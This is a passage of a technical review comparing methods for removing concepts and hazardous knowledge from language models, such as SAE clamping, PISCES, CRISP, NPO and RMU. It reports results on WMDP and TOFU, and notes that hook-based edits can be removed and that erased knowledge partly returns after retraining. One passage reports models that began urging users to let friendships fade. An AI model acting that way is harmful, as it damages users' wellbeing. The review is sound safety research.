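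LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the examples used to compute the edit, and it does not cover nonlinear predictors. For example, suppose an activation is +1 or −1 equally often when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Both groups average zero, so LEACE removes nothing, yet a nonlinear predictor can identify the concept perfectly from the activation's absolute value. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies this harder goal and also describes a trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping useful information.

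### Nonlinear readouts

The proof that a linear edit cannot separate two directions on one line does not cover nonlinear functions, which networks also contain. The toy network with two features on one axis stored them as h = x₁ − x₂. Multiplying h by any number scales both features equally. But when only one feature is present, applying a ReLU to h leaves the first unchanged and deletes the second.

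An editor can also leave h unchanged and silence only the output for the second feature, ReLU(−h), which is roughly what Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to do. The output for the first feature then stays the same, including its mistakes. An input with strengths 0.6 and 0.3 gives h = 0.3, and so does the first feature alone at strength 0.3, so no readout of h, linear or nonlinear, can give the correct strengths for both inputs.

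Nonlinear edits may also face limits. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines unlearning in diffusion models, a common type of image generator. It proves that, under certain conditions, no method can perfectly erase a concept and also perfectly preserve the neighbouring concepts entangled with it. The minimum damage to those neighbours grows in proportion to the entanglement and shrinks as the erasure becomes less complete.

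## The view that features must be separated first

Because a projection also removes activity from neighbouring concepts, some researchers think an editor should first work out how much of each feature is present and then subtract only the unwanted one. If this worked perfectly, a model could lose its knowledge of biology and keep everything else, and an auditor could check the edit by reading the list of removed features.

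Supporters of this view think ordinary fine-tuning is imprecise and hard to check. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning changes parameters throughout the model, many of them unrelated to the target, and often leaves the target knowledge in place. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) says an interpretable edit would give more confidence that it had removed the knowledge and not just suppressed it.

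### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns a layer's activations h into a list z of feature strengths, and the decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h. For the 768 activations in a layer of GPT-2 Small, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

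|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

over activations recorded from a large amount of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature strengths, and λ sets the balance between them. The language model itself stays fixed.

The second term pushes training towards separate features. The three directions in the triangle are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so an activation along the first could have strengths of (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1). Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. Training therefore tends to produce the solution with one active feature, which is usually the right one if features are rare. But the loss doesn't require a feature to match a human concept, so researchers have to look at the texts that activate it.

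Unlike a projection, the encoder can also leave a neighbouring feature intact. Suppose the unwanted direction v and its neighbour u have a dot product of 0.5. A text that contains only u, at full strength, has activity of 0.5 along v, which a projection would remove. An encoder that reads along v with a bias of −0.6 outputs zero, so the edit changes nothing. When only v is present, the encoder outputs 0.4, and a decoder vector 2.5 times as long as v scales this back to 1. But when both are present at full strength, the encoder outputs 0.9, and the edit subtracts 2.25 times v when it should subtract v once. A trained encoder may reduce this error by reading along a different direction. Still, the method works best for features that rarely occur together, and biology and medicine often appear in the same text.

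### Zeroing and clamping

Farrell and colleagues tested this approach on two small Google chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They recorded which features were active on bioweapons-related papers and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features active on more than a small share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1 per cent, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the papers. Then they clamped the top features, replacing each one's strength with a fixed value whenever it became active.

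To exclude lucky guesses, they used only the WMDP biology questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of 1,273 questions.

One feature was active on text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues clamped it while the model answered a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99 per cent, and setting it to −5 changed this very little. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99 per cent. Its scores on unrelated MMLU subjects did not drop at values down to −30.

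This result is a problem for the view, which seems to imply that setting a feature to zero is the right edit. Other features may have carried the same knowledge, or the SAE may have failed to capture some of it. A negative clamp removes the feature and also adds a large vector in the opposite direction. The model also became confident in a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would presumably have guessed.

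A control experiment raised a similar doubt. Farrell and colleagues used the biology features to detect relevant text but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This caused much less forgetting than pushing along the biology directions in gemma-2-2b-it, but it worked just as well in gemma-2b-it. In that second model, the SAE may have served mainly to detect biology text, and any large disturbance to the activations may have been enough to cause the forgetting.

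Clamping 10 to 50 SAE features together in gemma-2-2b-it lowered WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU, a fine-tuning method. It reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on general web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve.

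None of these experiments changed the weights. The method adds a hook, which is code that alters activations while the model runs. Anyone with the weights can remove the hook and recover the original model.

### Clamping only some inputs

Farrell and colleagues clamped a feature wherever it became active, even if a single word in an unrelated text had triggered it. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) instead decided whether to clamp based on the whole input. They calculated the share of its tokens that activated at least one chosen feature and clamped only if that share exceeded the 95th percentile for ordinary Wikipedia text, so about 5 per cent of such text still triggered the clamp.

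In gemma-2-2b-it, this lowered accuracy to 29.6 per cent on WMDP biology questions that the model had always answered correctly. RMU lowered it to 50.0 per cent and the earlier clamping method to 59.2 per cent. All three methods kept at least 99 per cent of the model's accuracy on selected MMLU subjects, but these were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so the result provides little evidence about neighbouring areas of biology.

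A test on Harry Potter is more relevant to closely related knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues tried to make a model forget the books but retain the contents of a fan wiki about them. The model's score on questions about the books fell by 95 per cent, while its score on the wiki rose by 5 per cent. But its ability to continue passages from the books word for word fell by only 45 per cent.

The researchers also chose features without any forget data, by searching a public database of feature descriptions for "Biology". With 20 features found this way, the method still outperformed RMU and the earlier clamping method, although they had to try several thresholds. This is some of the best evidence that human-readable features can guide an edit.

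*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) uses separate features for detection and disruption. When a biology feature exceeds a threshold in gemma-2-2b, the "Refusal Clamp" leaves that feature unchanged and sets a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to a large negative value. This lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on selected MMLU subjects from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 31.5 per cent with no loss on MMLU.

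RMU did much better in that comparison than in the one by Muhamed and colleagues. The two comparisons used different models, questions and settings, so the gap between two methods in a single paper is weak evidence about which is better in general.

Both conditional methods are hooks, and much of their success may come from detecting a text's topic. That is useful for a company that keeps its weights private, but it doesn't require separating biology from medicine inside the model. If a medical question activates enough biology features, the hook treats it as a biology question.

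### Imperfect dictionaries

An SAE may not give a concept its own feature. If the dictionary is too small, one feature may cover several unrelated concepts. If it is large, a concept may split, so an editor who wants to remove "viruses" has to find separate features for influenza, measles and HIV. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so if an influenza feature already accounts for texts about influenza, a general "virus" feature may stay inactive on them. Clamping the general feature would then miss those texts.

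Hatua and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries help. They trained four small models on TOFU's invented authors and then suppressed the features most specific to each author they wanted to forget. They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set, averaged over all layers:

| Model | Selectivity with 4,000 features | Selectivity with 64,000 features |
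|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the larger models but not the smallest. Hatua and colleagues attribute this to better separation between forget and retain features. That explanation fits the results for Llama, where the proportion of active features shared by the two sets fell from 94 to 33 per cent. In GPT-2 Large, the proportion fell only from 90 to 80 per cent, even though selectivity rose fivefold.

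Reconstruction error may explain some of the improvement. The method replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so anything the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost for every text. If this error caused most of the damage, one would expect a selectivity near 1, as in GPT-2 Large with the small dictionary. Larger dictionaries usually reduce this error.

An editor can avoid most of this problem by leaving the original activations in place and subtracting only the chosen features:

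h′ = h − α Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, α is the strength of the edit, and the sum runs over the features to remove. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) use this form in *Neuralyzing the Trace* because replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction damaged retained knowledge in their experiments, even before they removed any features. Subtraction keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which protects other knowledge but also preserves any part of the target knowledge in that error. Like the method of Hatua and colleagues, the subtraction is implemented as a hook.

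### Editing the weights through features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use an SAE to change the weights themselves, in a method called PISCES. Each layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons called an MLP, which prior work suggests stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Neuron i has an activation aᵢ and a fixed vector vᵢ stored in the weights, and the output of the block is

Σ aᵢvᵢ

Since the output is a weighted sum of these vectors, an SAE trained on the outputs can also break down the vectors. The edit then has four steps.

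1. Find features that strongly raise or lower the probability of words related to the target, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and check them by hand.
2. Run each neuron's vector through the encoder and select the vectors that contain a lot of those features.
3. Set the features to negative values and decode the result into a new vector.
4. Replace the old vector in the model.

This needs no hook and doesn't change the model's structure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the method on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, guns, golf and uranium. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. Finally, they trained each edited model on text about the erased concept, excluding passages that answered the test questions, and tested it again. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

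| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES spared similar subjects somewhat better than RMU in Gemma, but the two were nearly equal in Llama. The difference was larger after retraining, when much less of the knowledge returned with PISCES. Still, half to two thirds of the original accuracy came back, even though the retraining text did not contain the answers. Changing the weights is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge was removed. The experiment also had no oracle model to show how much a model that never had the knowledge could learn from the same text.

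The method works less well when the SAE lacks clear features for the concept being erased. It worked best for concepts that had them, such as golf and baseball, and did worse for uranium. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, better-matched features went with lower accuracy on the erased concept (a correlation of −0.72). An editor trying to remove baseball may find only a feature for sport in general. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that a better tool for separating features would remove this limit, since their framework can use any such tool.

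Small reconstruction errors also build up when PISCES rewrites many neurons. To limit this, it edits only the vectors in which the target features are strongest. Erasing concepts that needed more features still tended to lower MMLU scores more.

PISCES needed about a sixth as much computation as RMU to erase one concept from Gemma, not counting the computation used to train the SAE. That training takes a lot of computation, however, and Khoriaty and colleagues point out that these methods are practical mainly for models that already have an SAE. Muhamed and colleagues reply that researchers can reuse an SAE for many purposes, so they don't have to train a new one each time. That is a reasonable answer for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which have public SAEs for many layers, but not for a model that has none.

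Fine-tuning the model with an SAE as a guide can also make the change permanent. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) train a small set of added weights to keep the target features inactive on the forget set while keeping retain-set activations close to their original values. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) also combines SAE features with fine-tuning, on the grounds that hooks can distort activations and leave the weights unchanged.

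CRISP provides some of the best evidence that feature-guided edits can preserve knowledge closely related to what they remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 68.3 to 30.9 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 per cent. RMU lowered WMDP biology accuracy to 34.5 per cent and ordinary biology accuracy to 67.8 per cent. On cybersecurity, CRISP again removed more of the target knowledge than RMU, but it preserved slightly less ordinary computer science.

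Even these features mixed unrelated topics. In Gemma, one of CRISP's target features was labelled as being about flowers but was also active on text about viral replication, and another, labelled as being about financial crises, was active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing them could harm the model's knowledge of botany or finance. CRISP also trains the model to keep certain features inactive, and the model could do this by moving the same information into directions that the SAE does not capture. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may remain, but they did not test how quickly it could return.

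### Training an SAE for narrow targets

These successes mostly involve broad or well-known subjects. A privacy request may concern one person, and Zehavi and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE training tends to neglect such a small target. Let Eⱼ be the average squared length of what concept j contributes to the activations, and let Cⱼ be the fraction of it that the SAE captures. If the contributions and the errors are uncorrelated across concepts, the reconstruction loss is

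Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Improving Cⱼ therefore lowers the loss more for concepts with a large Eⱼ. In one layer of a Qwen model trained on TOFU, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions left in the forget texts after removing the background directions. At that ratio, capturing an extra 0.3 per cent of the background lowers the loss as much as capturing the whole target. The formula is idealised, but it gives a plausible reason why a standard SAE might blend one author into features shared by many.

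Their method, SCALPEL, changes how the SAE learns. They paraphrase each author's facts, rewrite them in other formats, and translate them into other languages and back. The SAE's loss then gains a contrastive term,

−log(P / (P + N))

where P grows as the feature lists for texts about the same author become more alike, and N grows as they become more like those for retained authors and Wikipedia. The SAE also has a separate block of features for what is common to many texts, and the editor never touches that block.

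Zehavi and colleagues scored each feature by dividing its average strength on one author by its average strength on background text. For the top five features per author in Qwen, the mean score was 1.9 with a standard SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive term alone, and 24.5 with both the contrastive term and the separate block.

They then compared the methods by how much more probability a model gave to answers it should keep than to answers it should forget. In the tests they used to choose settings, the standard SAE had a gap of 0.07 in Qwen, 0.09 in Llama and 0.31 in Gemma. SCALPEL reached 0.52 to 0.53 in all three, about the same as RMU. The simpler contrastive SAE did equally well, so the increase in the feature score from 4.0 to 24.5 brought no visible benefit on this measure.

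SCALPEL weakens the reply about the resources needed for training, because its SAE is built around particular people and can't be reused for every later request. Several authors also shared features, so forgetting one author might affect another. And SCALPEL is a hook, which Zehavi and colleagues say does not erase the knowledge from the parameters.

### Activation ranges within one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, try to separate concepts without training an SAE. They found that a neuron's activations on texts about one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. A neuron might usually be around 4 on business news and around 1 on sport. Their method, NeuronLens, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a neuron's activation for the target concept, then sets the neuron to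 zero only when its activation lies between

μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

This range includes nearly 99 per cent of the target's activations if they are normally distributed. How much it spares other concepts depends on how far apart the curves are. If two concepts have equal spreads and means two standard deviations apart, 69 per cent of the other concept's activations still fall inside the range. At three standard deviations, 31 per cent do.

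In GPT-2, the method worked well on a task that sorts encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. Switching off whole neurons lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on the target category and 15 points on the others. Using ranges lowered accuracy by 78 points on the target category and 1.5 points on the others. On the same task in Llama 3.2 3B, both methods almost eliminated accuracy on the target category. But accuracy on the other categories also fell, by 91 points with whole neurons and 66 points with ranges.

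General abilities suffered less with ranges than with whole neurons. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 7.9 with ranges and to 12.2 with whole neurons. The tests of forgetting measured whether a model could recognise a category of text, and forgetting a particular fact may be harder. NeuronLens leaves the weights unchanged, so it too is a removable hook.

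Haider and colleagues applied the same idea to SAE features. Suppressing only a range of a feature's activations affected the target concept about as much as switching off the whole feature, but did less damage to other concepts. This suggests that many SAE features still mix several concepts.

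## The view that behaviour can change without separating features

An edit guided by features can only be as precise as those features. Other unlearning methods don't use features. A developer supplies a forget set and a retain set, and gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used in ordinary training, determines which weights change.

The argument for this approach has five steps.

1. A user sees only a model's outputs, so an edit works for that user if it changes the outputs on the unwanted subject and leaves the others alone.
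2. Many different settings of the weights give the same outputs on the texts the developer wants to protect, and some of them give different outputs on the unwanted subject.
3. The retain loss rises whenever a change damages the protected texts. It therefore steers training away from harmful changes, even though nobody has said which features those texts use.
4. Two features can overlap without rising and falling together, because a nonlinear readout can respond to one and not the other. In the toy network with two features on one axis, for example, an editor can silence one output without touching the other.
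5. Gradient descent can therefore reach a setting that hides the unwanted subject and keeps the rest, even if no researcher could have written that edit down.

The first four steps show at most that a suitable edit exists. Whether gradient descent reaches it depends on the objective, and the simplest objective often fails.

### Gradient difference and NPO

Gradient difference is the method that runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, slightly simplified, it minimises

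L = −L_f + λL_r

L_f is the average loss on the forget set, L_r is the average loss on the retain set, and λ controls how much the retain set counts. A common variant replaces L_r with a measure of how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from the original model's.

The first term is the weak point because the loss on a token, −log p, has no upper limit. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss from 4.6 to 9.2, so L keeps falling long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The gradient doesn't shrink either, because the slope of log p with respect to the model's raw score for that token is 1 − p, which approaches its maximum as p approaches zero.

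Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they used the forget term alone on TOFU, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and its answers became gibberish. With a retain loss added, the model resembled the oracle only briefly. Stopping at the right moment would have helped, but that moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

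Their alternative, NPO, comes from a way of training models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Here x is a question and y is the answer to forget. π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the original model gave it. Their ratio r therefore starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. β is a positive number that sets how soon the method eases off.

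For each example, the slope of this loss is the slope from gradient ascent (training backwards on the forget set) multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, w is 1. With β = 1, it drops to 0.2 once the answer is nine times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is 99 times less likely. With a smaller β, w falls more slowly, so with β = 0.1 it is still 0.77 when the answer is 99 times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the classifier's weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

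They then tested both on TOFU with a Llama 2 model, using a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from the oracle's. When the model had to forget 20 of the 200 authors, only NPO with a retain loss both passed the test and kept most of the model's general performance. With more weight on the retain loss, it also passed when the model had to forget 180.

The retain loss also affected forgetting. As its weight rose from 0 to 2, the model resembled the oracle more closely on the authors it was supposed to forget, but the resemblance declined at higher weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves ordinary sentence patterns. An oracle that was never trained on an author still answers in fluent sentences with the wrong details, so a model that produces gibberish doesn't resemble it.

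### One RMU update

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the activations at one layer instead of the output probabilities. It minimises

L = average of |h(x_f) − cu|² + α × average of |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

The averages are over tokens. h(x_f) and h(x_r) are the activation vectors at the chosen layer for a token of forget text and a token of retain text, and h₀ gives the corresponding activations in a frozen copy of the original model. u is a fixed random unit vector, c is the length of the target, and α is the weight on the retain text.

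For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues used layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. Each update has four steps.

1. The program runs some hazardous text through the model and measures how far the layer-7 activations are from cu.
2. It runs some Wikipedia text through the model and the frozen copy, and measures how far apart their activations are.
3. It adds the two squared distances, with the second multiplied by α, and uses backpropagation to find the slope for each MLP weight in layers 5, 6 and 7.
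4. It moves those weights a small step down the slope.

At the first update the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the retain term and its gradient are both zero. The retain term begins to act only after the forget term has done some damage.

A single neuron with two inputs, no bias and no activation function can show what happens next. In this example, a forget text gives the inputs (1, 0) and a retain text gives (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap by 0.6. A third text, in neither set, gives (0, 1) and doesn't overlap with the forget text. Both weights start at 1, the target for the forget text is 6.5, α is 5 and the step size is 0.1.

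| Stage | Weights | Forget text | Retain text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| After one update | (2.1, 1) | 2.1 | 2.06 | 1 |
| After two updates | (2.58, 0.47) | 2.58 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| End of training | (6.5, −3.125) | 6.5 | 1.4 | −3.125 |

The first update also changes the result for the retain text because of the overlap. The retain term then reverses that change, and the final weights meet both goals exactly. The total change in the weights, (5.5, −4.125), is at right angles to the retain text's inputs. This is a small example of the argument's fifth step, because nobody specified that direction.

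The problem is the third text's output, which training on the forget text alone would have left at 1. Protecting the retain text as well moved it to −3.125. The linear map that removed v and kept u exactly likewise magnified other parts of the input. In both cases, the magnification grows with the overlap. If the forget and retain texts overlapped by 0.99, the change in the weights would have a length of 39 instead of 6.9.

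RMU brings the activations for all hazardous text close to the same vector, cu, so the model's later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the question was. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the model's scores for the next token more random and less confident. On 3,260 WMDP questions, the top scores were lower after RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the main effect as flooding the model with "junk" on hazardous topics, but also finds a deeper effect that remains after the junk is gone.

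The direction in which the activations are pushed seems to matter very little. An earlier version of the method, CUT, moved them towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one and got the same performance. That supports the view that unlearning doesn't require a meaningful feature direction. However, a model pushed this way stops answering because its later layers can't use the activations, so it differs from a model that never learned the subject.

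The length of the target vector, c, matters more. Dang and colleagues found that training fails to reach the target when the activations are already longer than c, which makes RMU weaker in the middle and later layers. Their Adaptive RMU sets the target's length in proportion to that of the original activations, and it works at most layers.

### RMU's results on WMDP

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. They compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random answers. SCRUB moves the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SSD finds weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set and shrinks them. MT-Bench, in the last row, scores how well a model converses.

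| Test | Original model | LLMU | SCRUB | SSD | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 59.5 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 39.5 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 5.48 | 7.10 |

RMU lowered scores on both hazardous subjects to near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and lowered MMLU by one point. It did about as well on a larger model, Yi-34B, where biology fell from 75.3 to 30.7 per cent and MMLU from 72.6 to 70.6. The comparison may favour RMU somewhat, because Li and colleagues adapted SCRUB and SSD from image classification. They also note that SCRUB does poorly without most of the relevant training data, which was unavailable here.

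At the time this was good evidence for the argument. Unlike the older methods, RMU didn't damage the model badly, even though nobody had identified a single feature.

RMU is still a common baseline, but it no longer has a clear lead. CRISP and PISCES, which use sparse autoencoders, did better than RMU on most of the tests in their own papers, while SCALPEL performed about as well as RMU. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. On the same Zephyr model, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent and MMLU from 58.9 to 58.1. Those figures are slightly better than RMU's, but the two papers report slightly different starting scores, and the gap is small enough that the methods may be equally good.

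The retain losses from gradient difference are also still used. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) applies both versions to WMDP, with general facts from Wikidata as the retain set.

### A toy network with two opposite features

It is hard to tell in a language model whether two overlapping features were treated differently, so Samanta and colleagues built small networks in which they could check. Each input has 16 features, and each feature is present 10 per cent of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses the input into four hidden activations, and a readout with a ReLU reconstructs all 16 features. The researchers gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions.

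After ordinary training, they froze the encoder and trained only the readout for another 5,000 steps, with an added penalty on B's output:

L = average of [(1/16) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

Here xᵢ is the true strength of feature i and x̂ᵢ is the network's output for it. Samanta and colleagues compared this with two edits to the hidden activations: deleting B's direction and applying LEACE. The table gives averages over 30 networks (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance).

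| Edit | AUROC for B | Error on A | Average error on all outputs except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete the shared direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Train only the readout | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

All three edits suppressed B's output, but only the trained readout preserved A's. The other two more than doubled A's error. A network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so deleting the direction made A's output useless.

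This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a network can't silence one of two overlapping features without harming the other. It shows less about what training can do, because each output has its own weights and the encoder was frozen, so changing B's output couldn't affect A's. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge this, and replacing B's output with zero worked equally well.

A language model uses the same scores over the same vocabulary to answer questions about biology and medicine. It therefore has to learn to distinguish the two during training, whereas the toy network had this kind of distinction built into its separate outputs.

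B could also have stayed detectable under the penalty. If B has strength t, the part of the loss that depends on its output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. Shrinking B's output to a seventeenth would not change how well the readout ranks inputs with B above those without it, and when Samanta and colleagues scaled the output that way, the AUROC stayed at 0.853. In practice, training often pushed the signal so low that the ReLU cut it off almost completely. The hidden activations still carried B, and restoring one number in the readout recovered much of the detection.

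### What the objective leaves open

The second step of the argument also weakens it. If many settings of the weights give the same outputs, it is hard to tell from the outputs which setting training has reached. A little further training may restore a model's old behaviour, as Shilov and colleagues found with RMU. None of the three objectives includes a term for how hard the knowledge is to recover. Distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy an unlearned model's outputs, is one attempt to make recovery harder.

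The third step depends on the retain set. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, which also protected some knowledge outside it, since Zephyr's accuracy on college biology held up. But its accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material. In a separate test, they used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law. Accuracy on those subjects dropped from 56.7 to 27.8 per cent, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, dropped from 71.3 to 37.0. The full MMLU score fell only from 58.6 to 54.5, so an average over many subjects can hide a large drop in a neighbouring one.

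RMU worked better without neighbouring subjects in the retain set, although including them is the obvious remedy and Li and colleagues had collected such texts for biology and cybersecurity. They think retain texts too close to the target reteach the model the hazardous material. In the two-input neuron, the required change to the weights grows rapidly as the two sets of texts become more alike, which suggests another difficulty.

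Retain sets in benchmarks can also be unrealistically good. TOFU's retain set contains questions about other invented authors, phrased much like the questions to forget. Ren and colleagues point out that this similarity reduces the damage, because gradient ascent penalises every word of a forget example, including harmless ones such as "the author of", and training on a matching retain example offsets the penalty on those words. A developer who doesn't know in advance what people will ask to remove can't easily prepare a matching retain set.

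These methods remove the need to name features, but the developer still has to know which behaviours to put in the forget set. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone had almost no visible effect. But when the researchers later trained the models only to explain science in that style, the models also began to urge users to let their friendships fade. Hahm and colleagues report that unlearning the second behaviour can prevent this, but the developer must already suspect that the two are linked.

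### Does training separate the features anyway?

In the two-input neuron, gradient descent changed the weights only along the part of the forget text that the retain text lacked, which in effect separated the two without anyone specifying how. If language models do the same, success with NPO or RMU would be implicit disentanglement, and the disagreement with those who want to identify features first would be mostly about whether a person has to do the separating.

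Some evidence supports this view. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU that compared a model's activations for text about authors it should forget, authors it should keep and authors it had never seen. All three kinds of text are similar in form and started with similar activations. After unlearning based on gradient ascent, the texts to forget formed their own cluster, while the other two kinds stayed together. Better forgetting tended to go with a clearer gap between that cluster and the other texts.

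A model can separate forget texts from retain texts without separating the features they contain. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to one about a retained author, the unlearned model often failed on both, and the activations for the mixed prompt moved towards the forget cluster. A model with separated features should fail only on the question about the forgotten author. This one seems to have learned to recognise forbidden texts and answer badly whenever one appears, much like the conditional clamps that switch on when enough biology features are active. The result also fits badly with true forgetting, since an oracle should treat forgotten authors the same as authors absent from its training data.

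Measuring the overlap between the directions for biology and medicine before and after unlearning would give better evidence. If training separates them, the overlap should shrink, and most in the models with the least collateral damage. Those models should also handle mixed prompts and keep medical knowledge that was not in the retain set. Even then, the separation might be a side effect of successful unlearning. To test whether it is the cause, researchers could hold the overlap fixed during unlearning and see whether selective forgetting becomes harder. They could also increase the separation on purpose, as contrastive methods do by pushing the representations of the forget and retain sets apart.

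In one toy-network case, the directions of features A and B were held exactly opposite throughout, and training still silenced B without harming A. Unlearning therefore doesn't always require separating features in the hidden layer. When Samanta and colleagues also let the encoder change, B's contribution to the hidden activations shrank to about 1 per cent of its original length. Training can thus stop one feature from interfering with another by weakening it, whether or not their directions move apart, and an experiment that measured only the angle between them could miss this.

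## The view that lasting removal needs a rebuilt or divided network

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so a developer who releases the weights needs unlearning that survives further training. Supporters of the third view doubt that a light edit to a trained network can achieve this.

After training, the same weights support many behaviours. On this view, the ability to answer questions about viruses depends on how weights are arranged across much of the network, so there is no separate part to remove. An unlearning method can stop the answers with small changes to the weights, but most of that arrangement survives. To bring the answers back, further training only has to reconnect it to the outputs.

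Removing the ability itself would mean reorganising those weights, which should take more work the more structure has to change. Unlearning that is both easy and lasting may therefore not be achievable in networks trained in the usual way. Developers would then have to either damage a network heavily and rebuild it from the behaviour they want to keep, or train it from the start so that the knowledge stays in a removable part. Suppression might still be enough against weaker threats, such as users who can query a model but can't change its weights.

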